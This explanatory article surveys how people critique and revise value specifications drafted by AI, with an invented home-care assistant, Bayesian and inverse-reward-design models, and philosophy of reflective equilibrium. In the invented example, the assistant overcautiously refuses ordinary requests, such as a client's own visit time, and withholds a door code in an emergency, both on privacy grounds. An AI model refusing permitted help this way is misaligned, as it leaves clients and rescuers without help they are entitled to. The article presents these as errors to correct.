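# Human critique of AI-drafted value specifications

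## How people correct an AI's draft of their values

A value specification is an explicit statement of what an AI system should pursue, avoid and balance, expressed in words, rules, numerical weights or code. People can write one themselves, as many developers do. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also draft one by inferring what people care about from their instructions, conversations or recorded choices. Those people can then test the draft on particular situations and object where it is wrong, and their objections are used to revise it.

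A draft is a value specification that an AI system has proposed and people may still change. A critic is a person who points out where the draft is wrong, and a critique is the critic's objection, with or without a reason. A case is a concrete situation used to test what the draft implies.

To critique a model's values, people need "an artifact that can be read, cited, and argued with", which is how Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) describe a written specification in *Living constitutions*. A model that learns only from people's ratings of its answers also ends up with values of some sort, but nobody can read them.

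### Forms of value specification

The most familiar form of value specification is a list of written principles. Developers often call this list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model to follow one. A typical entry is "Choose the response that minimizes harm", from *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and testing constitutions. A rubric is a checklist for scoring outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The response is not apologetic".

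A reward function is a program that scores what a robot or software agent has just done, and training pushes the agent toward higher scores. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions from instructions like "push the chair to the marked position". One line of such a program might subtract the chair's distance to the marked position from the score.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) defines a personal value profile as a natural-language description of the values that explain how one person rates things. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) sorts the values in a profile into five bands by questionnaire score, so a profile might describe someone as strongly prioritizing self-direction and giving tradition much lower priority. A normalized score above 1 puts a value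 in the top band, and a score between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as near average.

Objectives with weights are the most mathematical form. An example is "privacy 3, brevity 1". The score of an option *a* is the sum of each weight times the amount of that quality in the option:

U(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + …

Systems that learn weights from choices usually also assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks *a* over *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(a) − U(b)))), where U is an option's score. Equal scores give even odds, and a wide gap makes the person almost certain to pick the higher-scoring option.

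### Where the draft comes from

An instruction gives an AI the least information to draft from. Xie and colleagues' system starts from a one-sentence instruction and a description of a robot's surroundings. Shankar and colleagues' tool, EvalGen, uses GPT-4 to turn a developer's prompt for a task into proposed criteria, such as response length or tone.

Conversation gives a model more information about a person's values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had a model estimate the values of 20 people from a month of casual chat with a bot. They distinguish values (what a person deems important) from beliefs (what the person takes to be true) and preferences (what the person chooses over something else), and a draft can easily mix the three. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview people about specific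 dilemmas and write up what mattered to them. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow intimacy, but only intimacy is a value on this definition.

Preference data, a record of which option people picked, is plentiful but ambiguous. Suppose that in every pair a person saw, the more private option was also shorter, by the same margin. Their choices would then determine only the sum of the weights they give to privacy and brevity, so someone who cares only about brevity would look the same as someone who cares only about privacy. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A user typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and an annotator preferred the longer of two puzzled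 replies. The annotator wrote that the other reply sounded snarky and dismissive, but a model given only the choice might infer that people want detail.

Bell and colleagues therefore draft principles from people's stated reasons as well as their choices. They add general statements of what people want from AI, because people seldom raise worries about rare harms in everyday conversations with a model that already behaves well. Even a perfect reading of preferences would not be enough, because people also prefer things that harm them, as Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*.

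### The loop

Once a draft exists, people test it on cases. Applying a rule such as "protect privacy" requires an interpreter, the model or procedure that turns a written specification into a verdict on a case. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which compresses preference data into principles, the interpreter is an LLM that chooses between two outputs according to the rules, "if they apply". One version of its prompt lets the model fill gaps in the rules with its general knowledge of human preferences, and another discourages this. Whether a draft seems complete can therefore depend on the interpreter.

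Tools collect people's critiques in different ways. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) shows people three candidate replies at each turn of a conversation. People praise, criticise or rewrite a reply, and the tool converts each reaction into a principle. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) puts the inferences a model would draw from a choice into plain sentences, which the person affirms, removes or moves to another of five categories running from "prefer to skip" to "love". In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), people edit the text of film profiles directly, deleting a dislike the model wrongly inferred or adding an interest in horror.

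People often begin a critique by complaining about one output, but they have to diagnose the cause before they can fix the problem. In the workshops of *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), people start with diary entries about exchanges with AI that went wrong. They identify what happened, then why it mattered, then which value was at stake. They also have to determine whether the fault lies in the text, the interpreter, or someone's understanding of the facts.

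People can revise a text by editing it, but they revise weights less directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues fit the weights θ to a person's choices while adding a penalty, (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖², for differing from the weights θ̄ that the person's corrections imply. Whoever sets μ decides how much influence those corrections have relative to the choices; at zero, they have none.

Retesting means running the revised version on both old and new cases. In the workshop that preceded their tool, Petridis and colleagues found that people wanted to switch individual principles on and off to see which one was responsible for a result. EvalGen reports how many of the outputs a user graded as bad fail the criteria, and how many graded as good also fail. People's standards can also change as they judge more outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift, and some of their participants changed earlier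 grades. A version may therefore fail a retest because the critic has changed her mind since the revision.

### Kinds of critique and their repairs

| Critique | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A value that matters to the critic is absent from the draft | Add the value |
| Wrong trade-off | The draft gives up too much or too little of one value for another, or leaves the matter open | Change a weight, or state which value yields and how far |
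| Missing exception | A generally correct principle should not apply under some condition | Write the condition into the principle |
| Vague wording | Careful readers can reach opposite verdicts from the same words | Replace the words with something more concrete |
| Application error | The interpreter reached a wrong verdict that the text does not support | Keep the text and correct the interpreter |
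| Factual dispute | The critic disagrees about what is true or what will happen | Check the evidence before touching the text |

Specifications have omissions because their writers have only some situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in the context for which the designer wrote it. On a new type of terrain, the same function may produce behaviour nobody wanted. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that can open a cabinet by the handle or by prying at the edge of the door. With the critique "use the door handles", a person adds a concern for the furniture that was missing from the instruction.

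Petridis and colleagues sorted 79 principles that people had written for chatbots into unconditional ones, such as "Limit responses to 20 words", and conditional ones, which apply only when something has happened or is about to happen. Adding a missing exception usually turns an unconditional principle into a conditional one.

Vague wording and application errors are hard to tell apart because both first appear as a bad verdict. One workable test is whether a careful person could have reached the same verdict from the same words. Klingefjord and colleagues quote a principle from an earlier public exercise, "The AI should always do the right thing", which is so vague that it allows almost any verdict, so the wording is at fault. If no careful reader would have reached the verdict, the rule was misapplied, and rewriting it only adds clutter and may make it work less well in other cases.

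### An invented example

A home-care agency wants an assistant to handle messages from clients, relatives and carers. The agency, its clients and its critics are all invented. From a short instruction an AI drafts four rules:

1. Keep clients safe.
2. Protect clients' privacy.
3. Be brief.
4. Save staff time.

The agency tests the rules on three messages. In one, an 84-year-old woman who stumbled a week ago writes that she plans to walk to the shop alone, and the assistant tells her to stay in and wait for a carer. One critic, herself a client, objects to an omission in the rules, since nothing in them protects her independence.

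In the second message, a son asks whether his father has been skipping meals, which the father has told a carer in confidence. Answering could keep the father safe but would breach his privacy, and the draft offers no way to choose between the two. A care coordinator responds to the draft by asking how much privacy the agency may give up for safety. Rewording the draft won't answer her question. The agency has to ask clients where they would draw the line, perhaps by varying the case (one missed lunch, three days without food) until their answers change.

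In the third message, a neighbour says a client has collapsed behind a locked door. The assistant withholds the door code for privacy reasons, and a carer asks for an exception.

Suppose the clients accept disclosure without consent only when serious harm is likely. The revised rules then run:

1. Keep clients safe from serious harm.
2. Respect clients' independence. When a client understands an everyday risk, mention it and leave the decision to the client.
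3. Protect clients' privacy. Without consent, share information only to prevent likely serious harm, only with someone who can act on it, and only as much as that person needs.
4. Be brief.
5. Save staff time.
6. Exception: when a client has collapsed, tell the sender to call an ambulance, alert the carer on duty, and give rescuers the door code and urgent medical details without waiting for consent. Rules 4 and 5 do not apply.

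Retesting turns up two new mistakes. A man writes that he "collapsed on the sofa" after a good afternoon at bingo, and the assistant tells him to call an ambulance. A careful but literal reader could have done the same, so the agency narrows "has collapsed" to "is unresponsive or cannot get up". The assistant also refuses to tell a client the time of her own visit, to protect her privacy. No sensible reading of rule 3 supports that, so the agency leaves the rule as it is, and the developer corrects the assistant's instructions or gives it the case as a worked example.

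A daughter objects to rule 2 because walking outside alone leads to falls, but a physiotherapist replies that sitting indoors leads to more. Evidence can settle which leads to more falls, but not how much risk a client may choose to run. Some disagreements will remain whatever the evidence shows, for instance if relatives want to hear about every fall and clients do not want them told. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking such a provision "contested" and keeping the minority wording beside the main one in the document. They would do this if the disagreement survives informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group and concerns norms rather than facts.

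### Practices that look similar

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict their choices. They are judging outputs, so they have no text to check for missing values. The distinction between judging outputs and critiquing a specification is not always sharp. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had one language model lead people through a dialogue about an agent's behaviour. They then gave each person's dialogue to a second model, which acted as that person's reward function, so the record of critiques served as a specification.

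When people correct an AI's draft of their values, they change the principles themselves. Constitutional AI also has steps of critique and revision, but there a model criticises its own answers against a fixed list of principles and rewrites the answers. *Reflect* (2026) follows the same pattern as Constitutional AI.

Public input can also shape a specification without any AI draft. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that, for Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers gathered proposals from about 1,000 people on Polis, an online deliberation platform, and reduced them to 75 principles. OpenAI's consultation on its rules for model behaviour started from a text its staff had written rather than from participants' suggestions.

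### Why start from a draft

Stating one's values from scratch requires recall, while seeing that a statement is wrong requires only recognition, which interface designers have long treated as easier. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool built on this idea, shows users ways a text could vary, on the reasoning that a writer may not realise she wants a less deferential message until she sees the option. The eight professionals in a workshop held by Petridis and colleagues struggled to imagine how a passable reply could be better, to put their gut reactions into words, and to turn those words into rules. A draft does some of this work for people and may also include what they forget, since they often leave out objectives that they later endorse.

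Critiquing a draft is also less work for experts than writing one. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked finance professionals to compare three AI-written briefs and explain what would improve the best one. The questions were meant to take under five minutes per query, and the experts did not have to find sources or plan a text. The human work can still be substantial, however. LLMs drafted the scoring rubrics for *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on PowerPoint tasks, but people spent about 150 hours on them, including two rounds of review by six experts.

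The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose work *DimSteer* draws on, argues that people often form their preferences in context, from the options in front of them. A draft may therefore help to create the values it is meant to describe. In the study by Yun and colleagues, 5 of the 20 participants preferred the AI's portrait of their values to their own questionnaire answers, according to *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026). The portrait helped one participant realise that she had misread questions which the AI had interpreted correctly. Where no such mistake is identified, people might prefer the AI's version because it is accurate or only because it is fluent.

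## What a disagreement can show in theory

An objection may mean that a draft has the wrong weights, that it lacks something, or that the critic made a mistake. A small model helps to tell these apart. Suppose the home-care agency's draft contained only safety and privacy, and scored each possible reply as

U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

where f₁ and f₂ are the reply's scores for safety and privacy, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Take the son who asked about his father's meals. Option A, telling him, scores 2 for safety and 1 for privacy. Option B, declining to say, scores 1 for safety and 2 for privacy. Then U(A) − U(B) = w₁ − w₂, so the draft favours telling the son whenever safety has the larger weight.

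With weights of 3 for safety and 2 for privacy, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. A critic who prefers B disagrees with the draft, but raising the privacy weight above 3 would put B ahead. Her objection alone can't show that a value is missing, because changing the weights is enough to match her preference. It could show this only if she preferred an option that was worse for both safety and privacy, since no positive weights would rank that option higher.

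### Wrong weights and missing values

Suppose instead that the critic agrees with telling the son. She then sees a daughter's message asking the same thing about her mother. The scores are the same, but the mother has asked the agency not to tell her relatives, and this time the critic prefers B. Her first verdict requires w₁ > w₂ and her second requires w₂ > w₁, so no fixed weights fit both.

A different formula would not help either, because any function of the two scores gives the same answer when the scores are the same. Either something outside the scores matters to the critic, or she made a mistake in one of the cases, or the interpreter scored the second case badly. The scoring could be wrong because telling a relative against a client's explicit request is arguably a worse breach of privacy. If A deserves a privacy score of 0 there, it gets 6 points against B's 7, and the text of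 the draft can stay as it is.

The general version of this test subtracts the rejected option's scores from the preferred option's scores for each verdict. If some of these differences, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero, no weights fit all the verdicts. Here the differences are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which cancel. When the scores differ between cases, a contradiction may only mean that the values don't combine as a weighted sum. For example, someone might care a lot about the first unit of safety and hardly at all about the fifth. Cases with matching scores rule out this explanation.

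If the critic stands by both verdicts and the scores are right, the agency can add a value or an exception. The new value would subtract a penalty w₃ from any reply that goes against a client's request. With weights of 3 and 2, w₃ must be more than 1 to match the critic's verdict, but it has no upper limit. An exception would be a flat rule against telling relatives when the client has asked the agency not to. Both repairs fit what the critic has said so far, so the agency can raise the stakes to tell which one she means. If the mother has eaten nothing for three days and A's safety score rises to 5, A gets 17 − w₃ points against 7. If the critic now wants the daughter told, she is weighing the request against safety, but if she still objects however high the safety score goes, she is treating the request as an exception.

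### Allowing for mistakes

Real critics misread cases and get tired, so even a clean contradiction is only evidence. Bayes' theorem shows how much one objection should count. In this invented example, the agency thinks there is a 0.3 probability that its draft is incomplete, meaning that it lacks a value or an exception. A critic objects to a case with probability 0.4 if the draft is incomplete and 0.1 if it is not. After one objection,

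P(incomplete | objection) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63

A second objection raises the probability from 0.63 to about 0.87, but only if it is independent. If the second critic has read the first one's comment and is repeating it, the probability should stay at 0.63.

The 0.1 also has to cover every other reason for objecting, including wrong weights. If the agency suspects its weights and uses 0.2 instead, one objection raises the probability only to 0.46, so it makes sense to check whether new weights would satisfy the critic before looking for a missing value.

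Silence is weaker evidence than an objection. With the original figures, an objection multiplies the odds that the draft is incomplete by 4, and a case without an objection multiplies them by two thirds. It therefore takes three or four silent cases to offset one objection. Ten silent cases lower the probability that the draft is incomplete from 0.3 to under 0.01.

That holds only if the cases touch the missing value. Suppose the draft omits independence and all ten cases are about appointment times. The critic would be equally likely to stay silent whether or not the draft was complete, so the probability remains 0.3. The agency can't easily tell whether its cases touch the missing value, because it would have to know what it had left out. If it thinks it equally likely that all ten cases touch the missing value and that none do, ten silences lower the probability only to 0.18, and a thousand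 more cases of the same kind would not lower it further.

### What a clean sample shows

The agency may also want to know how often people would disagree with the draft in ordinary use. Suppose a critic reviews 60 messages chosen at random and objects to none. If she disagreed with 5% of all such messages, the chance of her objecting to none of the 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be about 5%. A common shortcut is to estimate the upper limit on this rate as 3 divided by the number of messages, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 messages without an objection.

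The limit applies only to messages like those in the sample and to critics like the one who reviewed them. If one message in 2,000 concerns a client who has collapsed, a random sample of 60 has about a 3% chance of including one. To find omissions, the agency has to write such cases itself. But it can't estimate the ordinary rate of disagreement from these cases, so it needs both sampled and written cases and should count them separately.

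### A stated objective as evidence

Inverse reward design applies the same caution to objectives that people write down. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers only grass and dirt, so she includes no penalty for lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight across if it follows the function literally.

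The method assumes that people tend to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the setting they are designing for. If w* stands for the weights Alice really wants and w̃ for the ones she writes down, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

M̃ is the setting she had in mind, and φ̃ is what a robot following her written weights would be expected to do there, such as how much grass it would cross. A larger β means she is better at choosing weights. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible w*, given the weights she wrote. Alice's setting has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and her true weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot learns nothing about lava from her reward function, just as the agency learns nothing about independence from ten cases about appointment times.

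Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulated grid world to test whether an agent that accounts for its uncertainty about lava can avoid it. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Their agent chose each step by considering the worst plausible reward. It entered lava less often than an agent that followed the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both agents did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target, since the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part, so the experiment tested the inference formula but not whether people write rewards the way it assumes.

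An agent this cautious avoids anything unfamiliar, even an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this problem. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes that procedure, in which the system asks people about the states where it is most uncertain. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the problem at the start by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments. It then treats each reward as one observation of what they want overall. The home-care agency could do something similar by writing separate rules for everyday messages, relatives' questions and emergencies.

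When an AI writes the draft, the relevant situations are those in the instruction, conversations or choices it worked from. For a critique, they are the situations the critic had in mind. The carer who wanted the assistant to share a door code was talking about a client who had collapsed, so her objection is good evidence about emergencies but very little evidence about door codes in general.

### When no objective fits

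Inverse reward design can find the right objective only if that objective is among the candidates the system includes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot observed terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, their linear reward functions could probably not express what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also starts from a prior over a set of possible true rewards. A Bayesian system assigns all its probability to the candidates it has, so it may still converge on one of them even if they are all wrong.

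Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate how well any of its candidates explained a person's behaviour. They modelled the behaviour x as

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · C_θ(x))

where θ is a set of weights and C_θ(x) is the cost of the behaviour under those weights. At β = 0 the person seems to be acting at random, and at high values she seems to be pursuing θ almost perfectly. The robot estimates θ and β together. If the most likely β is below a threshold for every θ, nothing the robot has considered explains what she is doing, and it can stop and ask.

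In one study, researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could weigh efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When the researchers told people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no term for, its confidence was low in every candidate set of weights.

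The method failed when values overlapped. From a different starting position, some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Similarly, if every reply that ignores a client's independence is also long, a system with no term for independence may infer that clients want shorter replies.

A poor fit can also occur when no value is missing. When people had to keep the cup close to the table, the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once and then moving it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually because that looked more natural to them, so a single demonstration could seem to fit poorly with a value the robot already had. Combining all 12 demonstrations identified the right weights. A draft can likewise name the right value but define it in a way that few people would.

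In a separate study, 12 people pushed the robot arm to correct it when it carried the cup too high or at a tilt. In half the tasks, the robot had no term for the problem, so a standard learning method treated the pushes as evidence about something the robot did have a term for. For instance, when someone tried to straighten a tilted cup, the method could wrongly change how close to the table the robot carried it. An agency would make the same mistake if it gave privacy more weight because one client did not want her daughter told. The assistant might then withhold information from paramedics.

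Bobu and colleagues reduced the mistake by scaling each update:

θ′ = θ − αp(Φ_D − Φ_R)

Here Φ_R describes the robot's planned path, Φ_D describes the path after the push, and α sets the size of the update. The probability that the push was meant to change a feature the robot represents is p. To estimate p, the robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have had the same effect on those features. If someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup also ends up closer to the table, they were probably not trying to lower it.

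On the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant term, the method brought its path significantly closer to the desired one than the standard method did. On the other tasks there was no significant difference. People also reported fewer unwanted changes, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method makes the robot ignore a correction it can't explain, but someone still has to tell it that the cup should stay upright. A written critique can do this directly, because the critic can name what is missing.

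The method becomes less reliable as the robot considers more candidates, since any single correction is likely to fit at least one of them. Detecting a gap then takes many varied corrections. This is a particular concern for LLMs, which can offer a plausible principle to explain almost any objection. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that a poor fit may mean only that their model of human behavior is wrong.

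Participants saw the correct path before they were asked for corrections, so there was a right answer to find. Inverse reward design similarly assumes that the designer has a true reward function in mind. It is less clear that a right answer about values exists before anyone asks the question.

### Making a norm more specific

One way to handle a conflict between two principles in a particular case is to weigh them against each other by intuition. In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), Henry Richardson proposed instead making a norm more specific by adding clauses about when, where, how or to whom it applies, until the conflict goes away. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, presents this as a way to keep the basic parts of an ethical theory connected to its use in particular cases.

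The home-care agency did this when it limited disclosure without consent to cases of likely serious harm. Anyone can check the next case against that text, whereas expressing the same trade-off as two numerical weights would hide it.

Specification works better for adding missing exceptions than for adding omitted concerns. A more specific norm still has to be a version of the original, so "Tell relatives whatever they ask" could not count as a specification of the privacy rule. The agency also could not have arrived at a rule about independence by adding detail to its privacy rule, so it needed a critic to raise the new concern.

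On this account, critique partly discovers values and partly creates them. The clients cared about privacy before anyone mentioned skipped meals, but they may never have considered how serious a harm would justify telling a relative. Their commitment to privacy rules out some answers but allows several others, so two clients could specify the same norm differently. Richardson would prefer the version that fits best with a person's other norms. That doesn't settle what to do when those norms, or the person's judgement about the case, might also be mistaken.

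### When the judgement gives way

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that either can be revised. Rawls treated even firm convictions as "provisional fixed points".

Suppose the critic wants the son told about his father's meals but does not want the daughter told about her mother's, and neither parent has said anything about relatives. The only difference she can find is that the son's message was polite and the daughter's was rude. On reflection, she doesn't think politeness should decide who learns about a parent's health, so she withdraws one of her verdicts, and the draft needs no change. If the agency had treated both verdicts as fixed, it might have added a rule about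 politeness.

Rawls thought a judgement should count only if the person making it was well informed, in a fit state to judge, and had nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The first two conditions are sensible for critics of a draft. A daughter who has just heard about a fall, for example, may be too upset to judge well. The third is harder to apply. It suits someone judging what is fair between other people, but a client has a stake in her own independence, and she is the person the agency needs to hear from.

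Rawls would also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement more likely to be rejected later but is no reason to exclude it at the start. Raz's view seems better suited to finding values that a specification omits, because a critic who says only that something about a reply bothers her may be reacting to a value she can't yet name.

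The encyclopedia distinguishes a narrow form of the method from a wide one. The narrow form looks for principles that match a person's initial judgements, with minor adjustments. The wide form also has her consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and other relevant theories. An AI system that compresses someone's choices into a list of principles comes close to the narrow form. To approach the wide form, it would have to show her competing drafts and the best arguments against her own view. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every possible alternative, so in practice people have to compare a few.

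The philosopher Norman Daniels added that background theories should support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgements it was meant to fit. So if an AI drafts a principle from 20 of a critic's verdicts, the principle's agreement with those verdicts gives little further reason to trust it. Michael DePaul suggested that considering enough cases would also expose a principle that fits only by accident, which is a reason to test a draft on new cases.

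Philosophers disagree about how much weight initial judgements should have. Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, while DePaul allows for something like a conversion, in which a person ends up rejecting her starting beliefs. This affects how to judge whether a revision has succeeded, because on DePaul's view a final draft could suit the critic perfectly and still conflict with most of what she said at the beginning. Critics of reflective equilibrium have complained that it is too vague to follow. Beisbart, Betz and Brun responded in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a formal model of a person's commitments and a theory meant to systematise them.

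Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle whether a critic has discovered her values or created them. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an account of justification, not truth. People reach equilibrium when they no longer feel inclined to revise anything, and two people may reach different equilibria.

### Preferences that depend on the question

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) uses an old joke about baseball umpires to explain two views of preferences. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, which suggests that values exist and people report them imperfectly. Another says they "ain't nothing till I call them", which suggests that people can form a preference while answering a question about it. Slovic thinks the research mostly supports the second view.

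The main evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people rank the same two options differently depending on how a researcher asks. In one study in a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But about 88% of the time, they set a higher selling price on the riskier bet. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

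A study of road safety programmes found a similar gap between choosing and matching. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing figure to make the same two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. Slovic explains that choosing encourages people to rely on whichever attribute matters most, because this is easier and gives them a good reason for their choice, while matching makes them think about quantities.

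This complicates the test at the start of this section. An agency might ask clients for verdicts on cases, which are choices, and also ask how much privacy they would give up for a certain amount of safety, which is matching. If safety is the more prominent value, it will probably get more weight in the verdicts than in the matching answers. The two sets of answers may then contradict each other even though the draft isn't missing a value. Before looking for a missing value, the agency should check that the conflicting answers came from the same kind of question.

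A reversal doesn't prove that there was no preference to begin with. People might have settled values and report them badly when asked for a price. Slovic replies that there is no reason to treat choices as the true preferences and prices as the mistake. Some economists eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have gradually worked out what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned to avoid penalties. Some preferences, such as not wanting to be burned, exist before anyone asks about them, and Slovic limits his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and medical treatment.

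Constructed values can still be better or worse. Slovic and two colleagues had argued that people who design surveys about the value of the natural environment should act like architects building a defensible answer, not archaeologists uncovering one, since there may be no existing value to find. The quality of the answer then depends on whether the process is open and well reasoned. Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors, who may help create a patient's preferences when they explain the options. MacLean thinks they should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. An AI that drafts someone's values is in a similar position, although it takes experiments to show how much a draft changes what people think.

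The agency can at least check how much the way it asks affects clients' answers. It could ask clients to judge several cases about missed meals, and then ask them directly how many missed meals would justify telling a relative. If clients set the limit at about three days both times, they probably hold that view fairly firmly. If their judgments of the cases imply a limit of one missed lunch but they say three days when asked directly, the agency has no settled threshold to copy into its privacy rule. It will have to show clients both answers and work out a limit with them.

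## What people and AI drafts leave out

Inconsistent verdicts can reveal that a value is missing, but only if one of the cases involves it. Comparing a list of values with a fuller one and counting what is missing is more direct. Researchers in decision analysis, which helps people and organisations structure hard choices, have done this for lists that people write and, more recently, for lists that an AI drafts. They call the entries objectives, which are things someone wants to achieve through a decision, such as keeping costs down or learning new skills.

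### What people forget

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, took MBA students through the same four steps in each of three studies:

1. The student writes down every objective that matters to her in a particular decision.
2. She reads a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticks those that matter to her.
3. She matches the entries she wrote to the ones she ticked. A ticked objective with no match is one that she recognised but had not thought of.
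4. She ranks or rates the ticked objectives by importance.

The students matched their own entries to the master list, so the researchers didn't have to guess what a vague entry meant. One broad entry could match several on the list.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school, already chosen | Business school, already chosen | Summer internship, not yet chosen |
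| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Length of master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Ticked, on average | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Thought of unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In every study, students missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later said mattered. In Study 1, students wrote down 7.4 objectives on average, but 71% left out at least one of their own top five, and 10% left out the one they ranked first.

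Students in Study 1 ranked the objectives straight after matching them, when they could easily see which ones were their own. They might have ranked those higher to look competent. Bond and colleagues therefore waited about a week before asking for rankings in Study 2. The omissions then looked worse, as 79% of students had left out one of their top five objectives and 35% had left out their first choice.

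Study 3 gave students the best chance of remembering everything. They were looking for internships and had a week to think, and the researchers sent a reminder partway through and encouraged them to consult other people. They still missed about as much as the students who had written their lists in one sitting.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the gaps very well. If it did, the students who listed the fewest objectives in Study 1 should have recognised the most new ones afterwards, but they didn't. The students' lists probably looked more complete than they were, because students were generous when matching their own objectives. For example, one matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an objective about meeting senior managers.

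The master lists had omissions too. Students in Study 1 wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the researchers' list, even though the researchers had consulted former MBA students when compiling it. Several students had named a school's diversity, ranking or alumni support, so Bond and colleagues added all three for Study 2. The students could improve the list because they had written down their own objectives before seeing it.

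A company case gave a similar result. In 1995, Ralph Keeney, one of the three researchers, began helping Seagate Software state its objectives. The disk-drive maker Seagate had bought about a dozen firms and wanted to combine them into one company. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. If an executive said little about customers, shareholders or society, he asked about them directly. He then sent each executive a written list to correct.

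The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the list, the managers agreed as a group that it described what the company wanted. Group agreement is weaker evidence than having each of the 12 executives mark the objectives separately, since some may have gone along with objectives they cared little about. Still, one executive had named 23 objectives and another had named 8, so an AI that drafted a specification from one manager's instructions could start with very different material depending on the manager.

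Bond and colleagues didn't test whether forgetting an objective led anyone to a worse decision. A student who forgot to write down "location" may still have chosen a school in a city she liked. Leaving a value out of a written specification is riskier, because an assistant that follows the specification closely may have no other source for that value.

### Whether people tick whatever they see

Students left about half of each master list unticked. That alone gives some reason to doubt that they were ticking items they had never cared about, such as "alumni support", because the items sounded sensible or because they wanted to look thorough.

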